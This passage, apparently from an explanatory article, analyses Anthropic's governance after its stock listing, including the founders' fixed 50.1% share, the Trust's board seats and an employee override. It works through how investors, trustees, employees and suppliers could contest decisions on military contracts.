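| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
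| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | A fixed 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, but has no general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

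Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner's reading of the final prospectus, but neither can vote those shares on ordinary matters. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. The buyer can then vote, but shares the same 49.9% of the vote with everyone else.

According to Lichtenberg, a Public Benefit Fund that Anthropic set up owns roughly another 5% of the company. The fund's 846.8 million Class N shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Bilanz reported that the fund could give money to nonprofits or support Anthropic's mission in other ways. Because the shares are Class N, whoever runs the fund has no say in general votes.

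The founders had no extra votes while the company was private. Anthropic planned the new stock partly to insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the plan. The plan took effect, so enough of those shareholders must have agreed to give up their influence.

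### Four directors against three

The Trust elects four directors, and the other three are elected by general vote. The founder share carries 50.1% of that vote, so the founders can fill all three seats on their own. Two of those seats were to go to Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who chairs the board, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. In late September, Anthropic had not named the third director.

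The Trust's directors are Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan and, apparently, Chris Liddell. The Trust has a majority only when all four of its seats are filled, and the fourth was still empty in early October, so the board could tie three to three. The charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break a tie. If the new charter does too, Dario Amodei would win any contract vote that split the Trust's directors from the other three.

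A chart in Zinner shows that one of the Trust's four seats requires additional approval, but not which seat or whose approval. If the founders or their directors hold that right, they could block the Trust's candidate and keep the board at three against three, so the Trust's majority would depend on their consent. If someone with no stake in the dispute holds it, the requirement may hardly matter.

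The prospectus also denies the Trust any authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). A trustee who objects to a contract can advise the company or work through the directors the Trust has elected.

Some decisions need both groups, because a charter change normally takes a board proposal and a shareholder vote. Unless Anthropic's charter sets a stricter rule, giving up public benefit status or adding a charter clause against surveillance work would need votes from the founder share and at least four directors, so at least one of the Trust's four would have to agree.

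The Trust's right to choose most of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article. Such companies do not need a fully independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its committee. The committee gets advance notice when the trustees plan to appoint a new trustee, so she learns of the choice early, but the trustees make it themselves by majority vote.

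In October the board also had a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. The committee might review a Pentagon contract if the directors regard military use as a safety question. OpenAI's mission-only rule also leaves open whether military use is a safety question.

### How the founder share works

Anthropic's founder share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, no matter how much stock the company issues or how little of it the founders own. Lichtenberg calculated that the founders could give away 98% of their shares and keep control. Google's founders, by contrast, hold shares with ten votes each, so their control shrinks if they sell.

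For now, each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth around $20 billion at the offering price. Together, the founders' shares make up about a tenth of the company, roughly twice the size of the Public Benefit Fund. These shares also carry ordinary votes, so the founders' total voting power is somewhat above 50.1%. According to Rijo, Dario Amodei can also vote the stock of two charities under proxies that the charities cannot revoke.

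The seven founders in the joint company decide by majority how to vote the share. They are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina reported that the group leaves out Ben Mann, although Anthropic said it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the founder share's votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so Class A shareholders decide the matter. For example, if 60% of Class A votes support a proposal, the founder share's 50.1% also splits 60 to 40, and the proposal passes with 60% overall.

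Seven people who all vote yes or no cannot tie, so on most questions they would deadlock only if someone abstained or left. Founders who disagree strongly about a military contract would also have a reason to compromise, because otherwise outside investors would decide.

The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still in the joint company. Until then, if four founders left, any two of the remaining three could direct just over half the vote.

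### The override

Before the listing, the founders needed support from large groups of investors to change the Trust's powers. Now they seem to need support mainly from employees. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust. The employees presumably take part through their Class E stock, which, according to Popular AI, gives them a vote on specified protections.

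Mowshowitz's summary does not give the share of votes this requires. If a bare majority of the Class E votes is enough, a popular chief executive could probably win when the trustees are unpopular. If the rule requires 75% or 85%, as the old charter did for various groups of shareholders, a sizable minority of the staff could protect the Trust.

"Overruling" the Trust could mean voting to reverse one decision, which would leave the trustees in place to object to the next, or voting to remove their right to elect directors, which would give the founders the whole board. The old charter's "failsafe" was a vote of the second kind, so the new override may be too.

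Requiring employees' consent has some advantages over requiring investors' consent. Employees know more about the models and the contracts, and many joined Anthropic because of its stated mission. But they depend on the founders for pay and promotion. They also usually own stock, so a costly refusal would reduce their savings. Rijo adds that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a rival, which keeps competitors' staff out of the vote but also takes the vote away from people who quit in protest and join another lab.

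### Investors want a refused contract accepted

Suppose the Pentagon offers Anthropic a new contract on "any lawful use" terms. The founders and the Trust's directors agree to refuse it, the government threatens to retaliate, and the shares fall from $83 to $60.

Angry investors might start with a nonbinding shareholder proposal asking the board to reconsider. Even if every Class A shareholder other than the founders voted for it, the founder share alone would defeat it by 50.1% to at most 49.9%.

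Investors could instead try to replace directors, as the hedge fund Engine No. 1 did at Exxon Mobil. But the founders would fill the three general seats, and investors have no vote on the other four.

Investors would have their best chance of reversing a refusal if the founders split. If three founders wanted to accept the contract, three wanted to refuse it, and one abstained, the founder share would follow the Class A vote. Investors with 70% of that vote could then elect all three of their candidates, but the Trust's four directors could still uphold the refusal.

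Shareholders' next step would be to sue. Suing over the board's balancing duty requires $2 million of stock, about 24,100 shares at the offering price, and many funds own that much. They would probably lose, because the test for that duty is lenient to the board.

Finally, the investors could sell, and a lower share price would make raising money more expensive. To raise $20 billion, the company would have to issue about 241 million shares at $83 but 333 million at $60. The founders would keep their 50.1% either way, so the additional dilution would reduce the other shareholders' voting power more than the founders'. The founders' shares would also lose value.

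The refusal would therefore stand as long as the founders and the Trust's directors supported it. Investors could pressure them to reverse it but could not force them to.

### The founders want to sign and the Trust's directors object

Suppose Dario Amodei and the other founders decide that Claude has become reliable enough for autonomous weapons and want to drop the limit on that use in return for a large contract, but the Trust's directors disagree.

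Amodei might simply sign, unless the board had already required advance approval for such contracts.

If the contract does reach the board, the Trust's four directors can reject it by four votes to three, but only if they all vote against it. If one sides with the founders, the contract passes four to three. The trustees could then replace that director and ask the new board to reverse the decision. This might take weeks, and it could fail if the replacement needs the additional approval and does not get it.

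If Amodei ignored the board, its majority could dismiss him as chief executive. The founders could keep him on the board but could not reappoint him as chief executive, because the directors choose who holds that job.

At that point the founders might turn to the employees. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, staff had to threaten to leave before he could return. At Anthropic, a chief executive with similar support might get his way through a formal override vote, without anyone having to resign.

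Employees do not always side with management. More than 4,000 at Google opposed Project Maven, while executives defended it. Many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its caution, so they might well vote against founders who wanted to sell Claude for autonomous weapons. The Trust's directors would probably win a dispute over a contract that was unpopular with staff, but they would be much less likely to win if the founders could present the contract as necessary for the company's survival.

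If the founders wanted to refuse a contract and the Trust's four directors wanted to accept it, the directors could also use their votes to instruct Amodei to sign, or to replace him with someone who would. They could not have done this in February, when they were not yet a majority of the board. The new structure protects the founders' refusals from investors but gives those refusals less protection from the Trust.

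### After the founders leave

If only two founders remained in their joint company in 2040, the founder share would lapse after 90 days. Class A shareholders would then decide general questions for the first time and elect the three directors the founders used to choose.

KSL reported that the board would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. With seven seats, two groups would have two directors and one would have three. If the three general seats were spread across all the groups, investors would need three annual meetings to fill them. Dividing a board this way makes hostile takeovers harder, but most large American companies have abandoned the practice this century because investors wanted directors to answer to them every year.

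Investors who wanted Anthropic to accept a contract it had refused could eventually win those three seats, but the Trust would still have four. The Trust's share of the seats does not expire, so Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

The trustees would be unusually free at that point, since they choose their own successors and can renew their terms without limit. A board they appointed could refuse Pentagon contracts for years while the share price fell. It could also accept work that the founders had always refused, and neither the founders nor the investors would have the votes to stop it. If the override needs the founder share, the employees could no longer use it either.

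Anthropic has also planned for the Trust's share passing to someone else. According to KSL, a new holder with no commitment to the mission would still face rules requiring directors to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose." Those rules would help only as far as a court could enforce them, and courts give directors of a public benefit corporation wide discretion.

### Pressure from suppliers and lenders

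Anthropic's computing suppliers have few votes but a good deal of influence through their contracts. The buyers in the private sale were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the investment arm of the chip maker TSMC. Five of them already provide Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Anthropic had promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion.

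Zinner reported that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within the year that began on October 1. The money from the listing covers them, but a company with such large obligations cannot ignore its lenders for long.

Broadcom, which has the most detailed arrangement, agreed in March to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash rent for equipment. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but those issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13%. On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate would add $400 million to Anthropic's interest in the first year, before compounding.

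Refusing a government contract is unlikely to count as a breach in itself, but retaliation for the refusal could frighten away customers, as it did in March. The lost revenue could then leave Anthropic short of money for rent or below a financing target. Rijo found that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue, but the published contract does not show the targets, so investors cannot tell how large a loss of sales would put the money at risk.

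The listing removed some of this pressure. Google paid $10 billion for new Anthropic shares, which counts towards financing it had already promised on certain conditions. Another $10 billion remained available. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and it paid half of that at the closing. The $12.5 billion from the two purchases had been conditional, and neither supplier can now withhold it.

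Suppliers might have their own reasons to dislike a refusal. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the Pentagon, and Hegseth's February order would have barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic if the government had enforced it literally. A supplier facing a choice between the Pentagon and Anthropic again could delay new capacity or ask Anthropic to compromise. It could also lobby the government to back down, since it would lose a huge customer and part of its investment if Anthropic shrank. Zinner notes that having these contractual rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

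Amazon could also apply pressure by selling its stock, though this would be cruder. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the listing, Amazon's 14.6% stake would be worth about $219 billion. Selling a large part of that quickly would drive down the share price, but Amazon would be one of the main losers.

### What Anthropic told investors

The prospectus says that members of the public who buy Class A shares generally cannot affect any shareholder vote or the election of directors, "regardless of how they vote," as Lichtenberg reported. It also warns that the governance structure may lead to decisions that conflict with "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests" and reduce the value of the shares, according to The Jerusalem Post.

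That warning is unusual because it includes the long term. Directors of an ordinary company can most safely defend a sacrifice by saying it will pay off eventually. Anthropic has told investors that some sacrifices may never pay off, which fits its public benefit status.

Nolan reported after the filing that the risk factors also cover the dispute with the Pentagon. This disclosure should give Anthropic some protection against securities suits if the government retaliates again.

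Mowshowitz thought the prospectus was less candid about safety. He wrote that Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" and trying to sound as much as possible like a normal company. If he is right, some buyers may not have understood how much money the founders would give up on principle. The first expensive refusal after the listing could then come as more of a shock, and a plaintiff's lawyer could quote the prospectus against the company.

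Critics had already complained about secrecy, and loops had urged Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement that might bind the trustees. Rijo reports that the exhibits filed on October 26 included the trust and founder agreements. Outsiders can therefore check more of the rules Anthropic had kept private for years, but large parts of its commercial contracts remain blacked out.

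Investors bought the shares despite these terms. The price fell close to $83 on the second day of trading but closed at $88.91, about 7% above the offering price. Large funds have campaigned against unequal voting rights for years, but they also want to own the fastest-growing technology companies. Demand at the listing shows that they would accept the terms at that price, but not how they would react if refusing a contract cost them a fifth of their investment.

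### Protection from investors, and who corrects a mistake

The case for the structure rests on what happened in February and March, when a $200 million agreement led to threatened losses of billions of dollars. A board that answered to ordinary shareholders might have found it hard to hold out while the share price fell every day. Anthropic's founders and the Trust's directors could wait for a court to rule, and find out whether the losses were as large as the company had feared, without worrying that a hedge fund would replace them.

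Anthropic's founders share their power more widely than Musk does at SpaceX. Four of them must agree before they can use their special share, and even then they do not choose most of the board. The Trust's directors can stop the founders on a contract, whereas nobody at SpaceX can stop Musk. This check works if the trustees fill the Trust's board seats and are willing to use them.

The structure also means that the people in control would bear only a small part of the cost of their mistakes. A 20% fall in the share price would cost each founder about $4 billion on paper, but each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, so the loss to what they plan to keep would be nearer $800 million. That may make it easier for them to refuse money on principle. But if a refusal was unwise, pension funds and other shareholders would bear most of the cost.

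Ignoring shareholders can also harm the public. The Jerusalem Post cited Meta, which for years resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety, then agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue. Those investors wanted more caution, and Zuckerberg's votes helped him turn them down. Anthropic's founders could likewise turn down investors who objected to a surveillance contract.

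The Trust is supposed to catch that kind of mistake, so its independence matters more than it did when investors had some power. A board that included the Amodeis chose the first trustees. If the founders and trustees come to agree about government work, public shareholders will have no vote that can overrule them.
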